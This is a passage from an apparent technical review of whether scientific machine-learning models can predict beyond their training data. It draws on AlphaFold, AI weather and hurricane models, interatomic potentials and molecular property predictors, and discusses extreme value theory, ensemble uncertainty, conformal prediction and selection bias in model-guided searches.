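Proteins usually settle into a shape with low energy. A program that predicts this shape must search an enormous number of candidate shapes and score how good each one is. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function for scoring candidates, and that it uses the correlated mutations in the alignment to find the right region to search.

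To test this, researchers gave AlphaFold candidate structures without the alignment and used its output to rank them. The rankings were at least as accurate as those of the best existing methods. This would explain why AlphaFold usually needs an alignment to predict a structure but not to recognise a good one. However, a network that had memorised the structures of a protein's relatives could also rank candidates well, so the result is more convincing for proteins unlike those in the archive.

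*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold accurately predicted which protein segments bind to LC8, a protein with many partners, and that AlphaFold's scores correlated with the measured strength of binding. The paper concludes that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function, but that this function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near energy minima.

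Such a function could explain both the successes and the failures. It would identify natural, stable structures, but it would be unreliable for a binding site packed with the wrong amino acids, or for the balance between the two folds of a fold-switching protein. Early interatomic potentials had a similar weakness.

### What an ideal learner could do

Data alone cannot determine which rule a model should learn, because many rules fit the same data but make different predictions elsewhere. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids, and Rathkopf (2026) points out in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that no realistic dataset can provide much information about most of a space this large. Every learner must therefore favor some of the rules that fit over others.

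In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an idealized method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It covers every explanation that a computer program could express and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. As data arrive, it drops the programs that the data contradict and reduces the weight of those that fit badly. Its prediction is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

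Solomonoff also proved a limit on its errors. Suppose the data are a sequence of zeros and ones. Let pₜ be the true probability that the next digit is 1, given everything so far, and qₜ the learner's probability. Then

Σ E[(qₜ − pₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K,

where E is the expected value under the true law, the sum runs over the whole sequence, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that law. The bound holds because the true law starts with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, which limits how much worse than the true law the weighted average can do in total. For a law that takes 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, even if the sequence never ends.

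The bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. Suppose a simple rule fits all weather up to 45 °C, and the true law takes ten more bits to write down because it includes a process that matters only above that temperature. The simple rule starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. Days at or below 45 °C don't change this ratio, because both rules make the same predictions for them. On the first day above 45 °C, even an ideal learner therefore gives the correct outcome a probability of about 0.1 per cent, whether it has seen a hundred earlier days or a million.

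After mispredicting a first extreme, an ideal learner using Solomonoff induction would correct itself at once, because one such day rules out the simple rule it had relied on. A weather model whose parameters stay fixed after training can repeat the error at the next extreme. The ideal learner's preference for short programs also often helps with unfamiliar cases. Adding a cap at the old record to an otherwise simple law makes the program longer, so the capped version gets less weight. The ideal learner could probably also predict the missing wing of Lorenz's butterfly, because the three equations are short. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but it shows that a learner can get the first extreme wrong even if it learns as well as possible from the data.

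### What a failure can establish

A failure is more informative when the test rules out other explanations. In the cyclone experiment, all the networks had the same grid, inputs and training target, so resolution and smoothing cannot explain why only some failed. The networks trained without strong storms had not learned a rule that covers such storms. These networks may still have learned much about other weather, as Pangu-Weather apparently did.

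Input errors cannot explain the failures on altered binding sites, because the researchers knew the protein sequences exactly. AlphaFold 3's predictions for these sites conflict with basic chemistry, but the model may still have learned an energy function that works near natural structures. The failures on fold-switching proteins do not rule this out either, since a network can evaluate one stable structure well without representing how conditions favour another.

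Underpredicted heat records are the weakest evidence of the three, because averaging alone can make a model underpredict records even if it has learned the atmosphere's dynamics perfectly. To show that a model hasn't learned a law, researchers would need to find errors larger than averaging, resolution and the starting data could cause, and check that the training data contained enough information to identify the law.

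## What allows a model to predict beyond its data?

A model can predict beyond its data only if it relies on an assumption that still holds there. Researchers can build such an assumption into a network or a statistical method, or they can use physics-based simulations to produce cases missing from the historical record. In weather, the best evidence of skill beyond the training range comes from a method that uses physical equations to extrapolate.

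### Two curves through the same data

Suppose a river has risen by 2 cm for every millimetre of rain in every storm on record, and the heaviest storm brought 50 mm. The simplest curve continues the pattern, so that x mm of rain raises the river by 2x cm. Another curve follows the same line up to 50 mm, where the river overflows its banks and spreads across the fields:

h(x) = 2x for x ≤ 50
h(x) = 100 + 0.5(x − 50) for x > 50.

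For a storm of 80 mm, the simple curve predicts 160 cm and the overflow curve 115 cm, though both fit every observation exactly. Solomonoff's ideal learner would favour the simple curve, which might be wrong for this river. Measuring the height of the banks could show which curve is right, but the rainfall record doesn't include that information.

Even a cautious assumption can fail. Engelke and colleagues describe a method that assumes a curve's slope (or a higher derivative) stays within the range seen in the data, and gives upper and lower limits instead of a single answer. In the river data the slope is always 2, so both limits for 80 mm are 160 cm, and the method wrongly rules out the overflow.

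### What networks do by default

A model trained on the river data will still return a number for 80 mm. Methods based on decision trees typically repeat the value at the edge of the data, here about 100 cm, which caps their predictions. Neural networks are less predictable. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) describes their behaviour outside the data as often uncontrollable, and cites a proof that two networks can agree exactly on one range of inputs but differ greatly on a wider one.

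Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found a pattern in one common type of network. Its units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network builds every curve from straight pieces. For very wide networks with two layers, trained on squared error, they proved that the output f approaches a straight line in any direction v away from the origin. Far enough out, a further step of length h changes the output by

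f(x + hv) − f(x) ≈ βh,

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. In experiments with deeper and narrower networks too, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. The predictions often became straight almost as soon as they left the data.

This default works for proportional relations, such as those between a spring's force and a small stretch, or between geostrophic wind and the pressure gradient. It underestimates how much moisture hotter air can hold, because that amount rises ever more steeply with temperature. The maximum vapour pressure is about 42 hectopascals at 30 °C and 74 at 40 °C, but a straight line continuing the slope at 30 °C reaches only 67 at 40 °C. Xu and colleagues' networks likewise failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

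Even for a proportional law, the networks extrapolated reliably only when the training examples covered every direction from the origin. They did much worse when one input was constant in training or some inputs always had the same sign. Weather data that paired strong winds only with dry air, and humid air only with light winds, would leave a similar gap, because it would have no examples in which wind and humidity were both high.

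Xu and colleagues propose building the curved part of a law into the network or its inputs. For example, if a network receives the quantity m₁m₂/r², Newton's law of gravity becomes a straight line that it can extend. Networks with suitable built-in steps worked well on sizes and values outside their training range in problems such as finding the shortest route through a graph and predicting the motion of several bodies. This is evidence of real extrapolation, but the researchers already knew the law in each case. The built-in step may also make no difference inside the training range, where an ordinary network can approximate it, so its value could be missing from standard test scores.

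Weather models and structure predictors have many components that the proof does not cover, but it gives reason to doubt that training on squared error alone necessarily caps predictions at the most extreme value in the training data.

### Assuming the shape of the tail

Extreme value theory makes an assumption about how quickly large values become rare. For most familiar distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow the generalised Pareto law,

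P(X ≤ x | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ sets the typical size of an excess, and γ controls the shape of the tail. If γ is positive, very large values remain fairly likely. If γ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit at u − σ/γ. As γ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential.

If values pass the threshold λ times a year on average, the level they pass once in T years is

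x_T = u + (σ/γ)[(λT)^γ − 1].

Suppose a town has two separate hot spells above 35 °C each year, with σ = 2 °C and γ = −0.2. For the 100-year level, λT is 200, so the temperature is 35 + 10 × (1 − 200^(−0.2)) ≈ 41.5 °C. The 10,000-year level is 43.6 °C, and the upper limit is 45 °C.

Forty years of records would contain about 80 such hot spells, enough to estimate γ with a standard error of about 0.09. If γ were really −0.1, the 100-year level would be 43.2 °C, the 10,000-year level 47.6 °C and the upper limit 55 °C. The formula can be used to extrapolate beyond the record, but a small error in γ causes larger errors the further it is extrapolated.

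Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, could test this kind of extrapolation because they had 7,424 AI forecasts for each starting day. They fitted a related formula for maximum values to only 58 of the forecasts, estimated the level that one forecast in 1,000 should exceed, and compared it with the level in the full set. The estimates were about 0.25 °C too low on average, but up to 4 °C too low in some places. Their 95 per cent ranges contained the full set's level in 91.7 per cent of places. The formula therefore has some skill beyond the data it was fitted to, at least when all the values come from the same model and season.

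Real climate records are harder to extrapolate from because the climate changes and the worst events may have unusual causes. Risser and colleagues note that the 2021 heat in western North America went well above the theory's upper limit for the region's past climate. A method that ruled out such temperatures would have led people to underestimate the danger.

The theory can also extend a neural network's forecasts. The network estimates the threshold, σ and γ from the day's conditions, and the formula uses them to calculate the tail of the distribution. Unlike the conversion of single forecasts discussed earlier, this method can assign a record-breaking value a probability above zero.

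### Assuming where the noise enters

Engression, developed by Shen and Meinshausen, uses random variation in the outcomes to get information about unseen inputs. Most regression methods assume that noise η is added to the output of a rule g, so Y = g(X) + η. Engression can instead assume that the noise is added to the input, so Y = g(X + η). Wind damage might fit this model if it depends on the gust that hits a building but the data contain only the average wind nearby.

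Suppose the rule is to square the input, the training inputs run from 0 to 10, and the noise lies between −2 and 2. If the noise is added after squaring, outcomes at an input of 10 range from 98 to 102 and contain no information about larger inputs. If it is added to the input before squaring, they range from 8² = 64 to 12² = 144. The highest outcome is then the rule's value at 12, which is beyond the largest training input.

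To use this information, a model must learn the full distribution of outcomes, because the information is lost in their average. The rule must also always rise or always fall, so that the model can match the largest outcomes with one end of the noise. More noise then helps because it reaches further beyond the data.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that the method can extrapolate under these conditions and report good results on simulated and real data. Their analysis of quadratic models shows that the method defaults to a straight line when the assumption about noise is wrong. Most of the theory covers a single input, whereas a weather model has millions. Training on a probability score, as WeatherNext 2's developers did, is not enough to make a model extrapolate this way, because the noise must also enter in the right place.

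### Symmetries and conservation laws

A symmetry makes some unseen cases equivalent to familiar ones. In Lorenz's butterfly, the three equations still hold if x and y both change sign and z stays the same, so each wing is a mirror image of the other. A network with this symmetry built in could learn from one wing and forecast the other, which Scher and Messori's ordinary networks could not do. The symmetry would not help with a state further out than anything in either wing, because the mirror image of that state would also be missing from the training data.

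Conservation laws rule out impossible answers, such as a storm that keeps dropping more water than the air contains and the winds bring in. But several answers may remain. Both river curves can conserve water, because in the overflow curve the water missing from the channel is on the fields.

Messori and colleagues describe physical constraints as a largely untested way to improve forecasts outside the training range. The cyclone experiment is a reason for caution, because FourCastNet's failure on unseen storms did not seem to come from violating a physical balance.

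### Using AI to find a physical model's extremes

A physics-based climate model can produce heatwaves hotter than any on record, but only if it runs long enough. Sampling a once-in-10,000-years heatwave directly would take at least 100,000 simulated years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by using an AI emulator to decide which simulations to continue (*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*).

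The emulator was trained on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple physical climate model. The search for extreme heat over France or the US Midwest in the week from 1 August began with 400 PlaSim runs started on 2 July. At set times, the emulator forecast how each run would turn out. The algorithm duplicated the runs that were heading for extreme heat and stopped many of the others. It also adjusted the probabilities, so if one run became four equal copies, each counted for a quarter as much.

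PlaSim is fast enough that the researchers could compare the results with 50,000 ordinary runs.

| Method | Accuracy for week-long heatwaves |
|---|---|
| 400 PlaSim runs guided by the emulator | Accurate up to once in 50,000 years |
| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | Accurate up to about once in 50 years |
| 400 PlaSim runs, favouring those already hot | Wrongly suggests an upper limit beyond about once in 100 years |
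| Extreme value theory applied to 400 ordinary runs | Right answer within its range, but the range is up to four times wider |
| 50,000 runs of the emulator alone | Wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade |

The guided runs also developed realistically. Three days before the French heatwaves, for example, high pressure built up over the British Isles, as it did in the 50,000 ordinary runs.

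This is strong evidence that the emulator and PlaSim together have skill beyond the emulator's 100 years of training data. The emulator could not simulate the rarest heatwaves with the right frequency, but it could rank the runs by how promising they were, and PlaSim's equations determined how hot each run became. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether PlaSim's extremes match those of the real atmosphere, and they kept its climate constant.

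### Turning ordinary hurricanes into extreme ones

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from the real atmosphere a few days before an ordinary hurricane would have passed offshore, and search directly for a small change that makes the hurricane strike the US East Coast as Sandy did in 2012. They use NeuralGCM, the hybrid of physical equations and a neural network, because with it they can calculate how every part of the starting state affects the final storm.

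Each search minimises a total of the form

(forecast pressure-surface height − target height)² + α × (average squared change to the starting state),

plus a smaller penalty for unrealistic jumps in the first hour. The program adjusts the starting state slightly, runs the forecast again and repeats this 1,000 times. A larger α keeps the starting state closer to the real one.

Hurricane Fiona moved north towards Canada in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned west and merged with a trough, a dip in the high-altitude winds. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the trough and the rest of the surroundings, and little from changes to the hurricane itself. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into storms with central pressures of 922 to 936 hectopascals.

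The storm's strength depends heavily on α. Making α five times larger weakened the Fiona storm to 940 hectopascals, and removing the penalty deepened it to 896. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 similarly sized random changes to the starting state, none produced anything close to the extreme storm.

### 7,424 versions of one summer

Risser and colleagues instead ran so many forecasts that rare outcomes would turn up by chance. For each day from June to August 2023, they ran 29 versions of the weather model SFNO, each trained separately on data ending in 2016 and started from 256 slightly different states. They examined the forecasts about ten days ahead, when they had spread apart but still reflected that summer's weather.

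Observed heat fell outside the range of the 50-member IFS-ENS in 5.8 per cent of cases, and outside the range of the 7,424-member SFNO ensemble in 0.6 per cent. Ensemble size alone should greatly reduce such misses. Over all days, the real temperature should exceed every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble about once in 51 cases, and every member of a perfect 7,424-member ensemble about once in 7,425. The tenfold drop in misses is useful to planners, but it is weak evidence that SFNO extrapolates well.

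The researchers also compared the hottest 0.1 per cent of outcomes with an extreme-value extrapolation from IFS-ENS. On about 30 per cent of land, the huge ensemble was hotter than the extrapolation could readily explain, typically by 1 to 3 °C. This could mean that the extrapolation misses plausible heat, or that SFNO, which like ACE2 receives no information about soil moisture, produces heat that could not occur.

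Risser and colleagues say they did not set out to test whether the ensemble can exceed the extremes in its training climate. The ensemble provides SFNO's estimate of how much hotter one summer might have been, and many of those temperatures may have occurred in earlier years.

### Checking an extreme that has never happened

No one can compare a simulated extreme with an observation of the same event, but researchers can test the method where the answer is known, as Lancelin and colleagues did with 50,000 PlaSim runs. This tests the sampling but not the physical model, and few detailed climate models are fast enough to allow it.

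Another check is to give the same starting state to a different model. Hakim and Agrawal ran their Fiona case in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose neural networks had been trained separately. The storm reached 927 and 929 hectopascals, slightly weaker than in the original run but still deeper than Sandy. But these versions share much of their design and training data, and none resolves a hurricane's core. The researchers have not yet repeated the test in a detailed traditional model. Such a test is especially important for a storm found by optimisation, because optimisation favours any fault in the model that helps to lower the pressure.

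Researchers can also compare the conditions behind an extreme event with observations. The trough in the Fiona case cooled to −22 °C about 5.5 km above the ground, while the lowest temperature measured at that height over Wallops Island, Virginia, at the same date and hour was −21 °C. The trough was close to the observed limit, but the event would also require a hurricane to arrive at the right moment. Risser and colleagues used station records from Greenland to check that some of their most surprising temperatures were realistic. Researchers can use such checks to identify impossible events, but not to establish how likely an event is.

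Simulated extremes might also help train better forecasting models, as both Lancelin and colleagues and Hakim and Agrawal suggest. A similar approach worked for interatomic potentials under pressure, but in that case researchers could calculate the correct answers. A weather model trained on simulated storms could also learn the simulator's errors. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested.

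### Steering a physics-based forecast with AI

AI models are often better at predicting large weather patterns, while physics-based models usually produce more realistic peaks. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, combine the two by continually pulling ECMWF's physics-based forecast towards one from a version of AIFS. They add a term to the equations for temperature (adjusted for humidity) and the rotation of the air:

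rate of change = physics − (X_physics − X_AI)/τ,

where X is the quantity in each forecast and τ is 12 hours. If the physics-based forecast is 2 °C warmer than the AI forecast, the extra term cools it at about 0.17 °C an hour. The correction applies only to patterns more than about 2,000 km across and only below the stratosphere, so the physical equations still produce the smaller details.

In tests from June 2024 to February 2026, the hybrid's large-scale forecasts stayed accurate for up to 1.5 days longer in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours longer elsewhere. The number of very poor six-day forecasts fell from 14 to 9 over North America and from 12 to 5 over East Asia. Errors in the positions of tropical cyclones shrank by up to 50 km, while forecasts of cyclone strength changed little.

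The hybrid also reduced errors for temperatures above 35 °C and below −10 °C by up to 9 per cent, measured against weather stations with a score that emphasises extremes. For heavy rain, it improved by up to 5 per cent over hills and mountains in summer but did slightly worse in winter, which could be due to chance. These thresholds are fixed and many places pass them regularly, so the gains are good evidence of better skill on familiar extremes but little evidence of better skill on record-breaking events.

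In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to an ensemble by steering each of 50 physics-based members towards its own AI forecast. Cyclone track forecasts improved again, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time between days three and six. Beyond the first 12 hours, peak winds were 10 to 15 knots too weak in both the hybrid and the ordinary physics-based ensemble, compared with 23 to 30 knots too weak in the AI ensemble. Five days ahead, the hybrid produced extreme wind, cold and rain about as often as the ordinary ensemble did. It therefore kept the physics-based model's strengths on extremes but also its tendency to produce too few of them.

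A flood in northern China in July 2023 is a more demanding example. Messori and colleagues report that a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied its boundary conditions, compared with three days when an American physics-based model supplied them. The regional model calculated the rain itself, so Pangu-Weather's training data did not directly limit the rainfall total. But this was a single event chosen because it was extreme, and a hybrid can still go wrong if the AI model shifts its forecast of an unprecedented large-scale weather pattern towards familiar ones.

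## Can users tell in advance when a deployed model will fail?

Users can sometimes predict a deployed model's average error, and they can often predict which kinds of cases it will get wrong. It is harder to tell whether a particular output is wrong. Warning signals work best on familiar cases, and on unfamiliar ones they can stay low while the error grows. Using a model to search for the best drug or material adds to the problem, because the search tends to pick candidates that the model overrates.

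### When scores on familiar data carry over

Developers usually choose between models by their scores on familiar data. This works if the models that do best there also do best on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For most pairs of familiar and new test sets, the results lay close to a line,

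Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model that scores 84 per cent on familiar images will score 69 per cent on new ones, and a model that scores 97.7 per cent will score 93.3. For satellite images from later years, the line fitted 162 models with an R² of 0.984.

Users can predict with the line only after someone has measured a and b by testing some models on the new data. Some tasks may also have no line. Among models that detected tumours in familiar tissue slides with 95 per cent accuracy, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this scatter.

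Chemistry has examples of both patterns. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, trained 14 kinds of model to predict properties such as toxicity, and used ten methods to choose which molecules to withhold from training. When they withheld molecules with particular core structures (scaffolds), scores on familiar and withheld molecules had a correlation of about 0.9. When they withheld whole clusters of similar molecules, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and in some tests it was negative. The scaffold test is easy because each scaffold had only about two molecules on average, so a molecule very similar to a withheld one often remained in the training data under another scaffold.

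A test can also be so hard that it underestimates a model's performance. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that scaffold tests overestimate how well models will find active drugs, but tests on very dissimilar molecules can underestimate it. Training on older molecules and testing on newer ones gave the most realistic estimates. In *ChemTorch*, a comparison of models that predict properties of chemical reactions, four models kept the same ranking on every kind of unfamiliar reaction tested, so rankings can carry over in chemistry, though developers can't assume they will.

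An interatomic potential's average score can fail to predict its accuracy on a particular property, even for the same material, so users have to test the properties they need. Orb-v3 had the lowest average errors in the zirconia tests by Zanineli and colleagues, but the version they studied further had an average error of 66 per cent on surface energies, compared with 16 per cent for a version of MACE-MP. Fine-tuning reduced Orb-v3's surface error to 6 per cent but raised its error in vibration frequencies from 0.54 to 3.07 terahertz.

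### Which kinds of case go wrong

A model's weak areas are often easy to see once researchers have tested it on several kinds of case. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) examined predictions of the energy needed to split a crystal in two. One leading potential had errors of about 1 to 4 per cent for alkaline earth metals such as magnesium, but 39 per cent for chlorine and 80 per cent for bromine. Percentages may exaggerate this contrast, because a small absolute error is a large share of a weak bond's energy. Still, a chemist who had seen these results would know to check the model's predictions for bromine.

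Whether a model fails depends on the property it predicts as well as the material. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark of molecular models, found that some models predicted density and heat capacity about as well for unfamiliar molecules as for familiar ones. No model did well on unfamiliar molecules for four electronic properties, including the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread.

Distance from the training data can help identify difficult cases before anyone measures an error. Fooladi and colleagues measured how far each withheld molecule was from its five most similar training molecules. They then ranked their methods of withholding molecules by this distance and by how much the models' scores fell. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. This result applies to groups of molecules and is a weaker guide to any single one.

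Distance from the training data is least useful for predicting failure in a novel regime, such as an altered binding site, because an input can closely resemble the training data even though the relationship between input and output has changed.

### Warning signals for a single prediction

A common way to estimate the error of one prediction is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. Another is to measure how far the input lies from the training data, usually using the network's internal features. A developer can also train a small second network to predict the main network's errors. Researchers often judge these signals by rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting predictions by the signal also sorts them by error, and 0 if there is no relation between the two orders.

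Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, measured the disagreement between four separately trained copies of AIMNet2, a potential for molecules. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven existing potentials with different designs. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, compared three signals that need only one main network, including a "shallow ensemble" of small networks that all use the main network's internal features.

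| Study | Signal | Test cases | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehdi and colleagues | Disagreement of four copies of one potential | 3.76 million molecules | 0.23 |
| Liu and colleagues | Disagreement of eleven different potentials | Over a million inorganic structures | 0.87 |
| Schmid and colleagues | Distance from training data | Familiar crystals | 0.26 |
| Schmid and colleagues | Predicted variance | Familiar crystals | 0.63 |
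| Schmid and colleagues | Shallow ensemble | Familiar crystals | 0.64 |
| Schmid and colleagues | The same three signals | Molecules on surfaces, seven datasets | From below 0 to 0.76 |

The values for familiar crystals are for MACE-MP-0. The studies are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues predicted errors in forces and the others predicted errors in energies. The result of 0.87 may also be partly due to the very wide range of forces in the test, since structures with huge forces tend to produce both large disagreements and large errors. But the disagreement was useful in practice. In one dataset of metal alloys, discarding the structures with the most disagreement, less than 5 per cent of the total, reduced the typical force error from 10 to below 0.1 electronvolts per ångström. This worked less well for carbon.

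The last row of the table is the hardest test, because the signals were developed on crystals, without any examples of molecules on surfaces. A negative correlation means that predictions with stronger warnings tended to be more accurate. The shallow ensemble had negative correlations on four of the seven datasets with one combination of potential and training data, but on only one dataset with a better potential and more varied data. Further training on examples from the hardest datasets made the correlations positive, but a user needs reference calculations to do that.

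Mehdi and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could sort predictions into reliable and unreliable ones. It sorted 57.6 per cent of molecules correctly, compared with the 60 per cent that would have been correct if every prediction had been called reliable. The test was slightly harsh because it flagged half of the molecules when only 40 per cent were unreliable. Disagreement did carry some information, since flagging half of them at random would have been correct 50 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on AIMNet2's internal features was correct for 71.6 per cent of molecules, and for 93 per cent of the quarter where its confidence was highest. However, it was trained on molecules whose errors were known, and the test molecules were probably much like them.

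### Disagreement that shrinks as the error grows

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested small networks trained on diamond, graphite and graphene far outside their training data. The researchers created sets of 100 networks in four ways, such as varying the starting weights or the sample of training data. They then stretched and compressed each crystal, by up to 20 per cent for graphite and graphene, and compared the predicted energies with density-functional theory.

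At first the networks disagreed slightly more as the crystals moved away from the training data, but the error grew faster. With further stretching or compression, the disagreement levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four ways of creating the networks had this problem, and SchNet, a more modern design, also gave overconfident predictions. For diamond, most of the correct energies lay outside the networks' predicted range, even though the training data included 759 diamond structures.

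The cause is unclear. In strongly compressed graphene, many of the networks' neurons were stuck at their output limits of −1 and 1, where they hardly respond to further changes. But many were also at these limits when the graphene was near equilibrium, where the predictions were good. These were small networks for a single element, so the study doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in large potentials. It does show that a structure can differ from the training data even when disagreement is low.

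### How networks can agree and all be wrong

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between networks. For any set of predictions,

average squared error = (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions.

Suppose three networks are trained on the river's recorded storms, in which it always rises 2 cm per millimetre of rain. For an unprecedented 80 mm, they predict rises of 158, 160 and 162 cm. The river overflows its banks and rises only 115 cm, 45 cm less than the average prediction. This shared error contributes 45² = 2,025 to the average squared error, while the variance among the predictions contributes 2.7. Because the predictions agree so closely, the forecast looks accurate to within a few centimetres.

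Training more networks on the same data won't reveal this error, because the data contains no example of an overflow. Networks can also share an error because they are all too simple to represent the true rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) addresses that problem with a method that accounts for a potential's own limits as well as its limited data. The estimated distribution of errors closely matched the actual one on test structures. But the method learns those limits from the training data, so it has no direct information about an effect that appears only outside that data.

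Networks with different designs are more likely to make different errors, which may help explain why Liu and colleagues got better results. But many potentials share training data and could still have the same gaps, as could AI weather models trained on ERA5.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Part of AlphaFold's network is trained to predict how closely each predicted structure will match the experimental one, so AlphaFold can estimate its own accuracy without a set of separate networks. Because the confidence score is also a learned prediction, it can fail on the same unfamiliar cases as the structure prediction.

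AlphaFold's confidence score is useful for ordinary new proteins but much less reliable for altered ones, since it often stayed high in the tests with mutated proteins and binding sites. Users have good reason to distrust a structure with a low score, but a high score is weak evidence that AlphaFold has accounted for a mutation.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into ranges with a guaranteed success rate. It needs a set of calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. In a simple version, a user measures the model's error on n calibration cases and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a success rate of 1 − α, the user then takes the error at position

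k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and adds and subtracts it from each new prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 °C, a forecast of 31 °C becomes a range of 30.2 to 31.8 °C.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor or its errors do not follow a bell curve.

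A heatwave hotter than anything in the calibration data breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only for average coverage across all cases. If 5 per cent of days are extreme, the ranges could miss every extreme day and still reach 90 per cent coverage overall by covering 94.7 per cent of the other days.

Schmid and colleagues applied conformal prediction to all three of their signals. They measured the average gap between stated and actual success rates, which can be at most 0.5. The gap was as low as 0.005 on familiar crystals, but it exceeded 0.35 for some signals on molecules attached to surfaces.

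Statisticians can correct for some differences between the calibration data and the data a model is used on. *Conformal Drug Property Prediction with Density Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2023) estimates how common each type of molecule is in the calibration set and among the new molecules, and gives more weight to the calibration molecules most like the new ones. This correction requires some overlap between the two sets and a constant relation between a molecule's structure and its properties, so it cannot restore the guarantee in a novel regime.

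### How a search finds a model's errors

Researchers often use a model to score many candidates and then test the best ones. Suppose a company screens 1,000 molecules that all bind their target equally well, with a true pK of 6. The model's scores are correct on average but have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.24 on average, so the top molecule scores about 9.2 and appears to bind some 1,700 times more tightly than it does. Screening a million such molecules would raise the top score to about 10.9, although none of them would bind more tightly.

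Real candidates differ in their true pK values, so a search can still help. If those values also had a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 would score about 4.6 above the average, and about half of that advantage would reflect a higher true pK.

A search also favours unfamiliar candidates if the model's errors are larger for them. Suppose all 1,000 molecules are again equally good, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 990 familiar molecules and 2 for ten unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar molecules will rank first about 90% of the time, so a low average error across the whole collection gives little protection against a large error in the top-ranked molecule.

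Conformal prediction does not give a reliable range for the winning molecule either. In the first example, a range of 1.64 either side of each score contains the true value for 90 per cent of the molecules, but almost never for the winner, because the search favours molecules with large errors.

Chakravarty and colleagues found that, for fold-switching proteins, selecting AF-cluster's structures by confidence more than doubled the share of wrong ones compared with choosing at random.

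A simulation can have a similar effect even when no one selects the top candidate. Simulated atoms tend to move towards arrangements with low predicted energy, including those whose energy the potential underestimates. This may be why structures from an uncorrected potential were of limited use for fine-tuning in Wong and Yang's tests.

### Running two kinds of forecast

ECMWF has run its AI model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. Forecasters can compare the two forecasts and look more closely when they disagree. This check is more independent than comparing several networks trained on ERA5, because one of the models calculates the weather from physical equations. However, both models start from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, so an error in that estimate can make both forecasts wrong.

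Forecasters can also combine the models. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which Pangu-Weather underestimated strong low-level winds over the South China Sea and ECMWF's physics-based model overestimated them. Combining the two took advantage of these opposite errors. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, the best system for every variable and lead time corrected errors in both AIFS and the physics-based model.

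### The better model depends on the price of protection

When two forecasts disagree, the choice between them depends partly on what a mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of protecting against an event and L the loss if it strikes without protection. The average expense, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) defines it for rainfall warnings, is

E = [(hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L] / number of cases.

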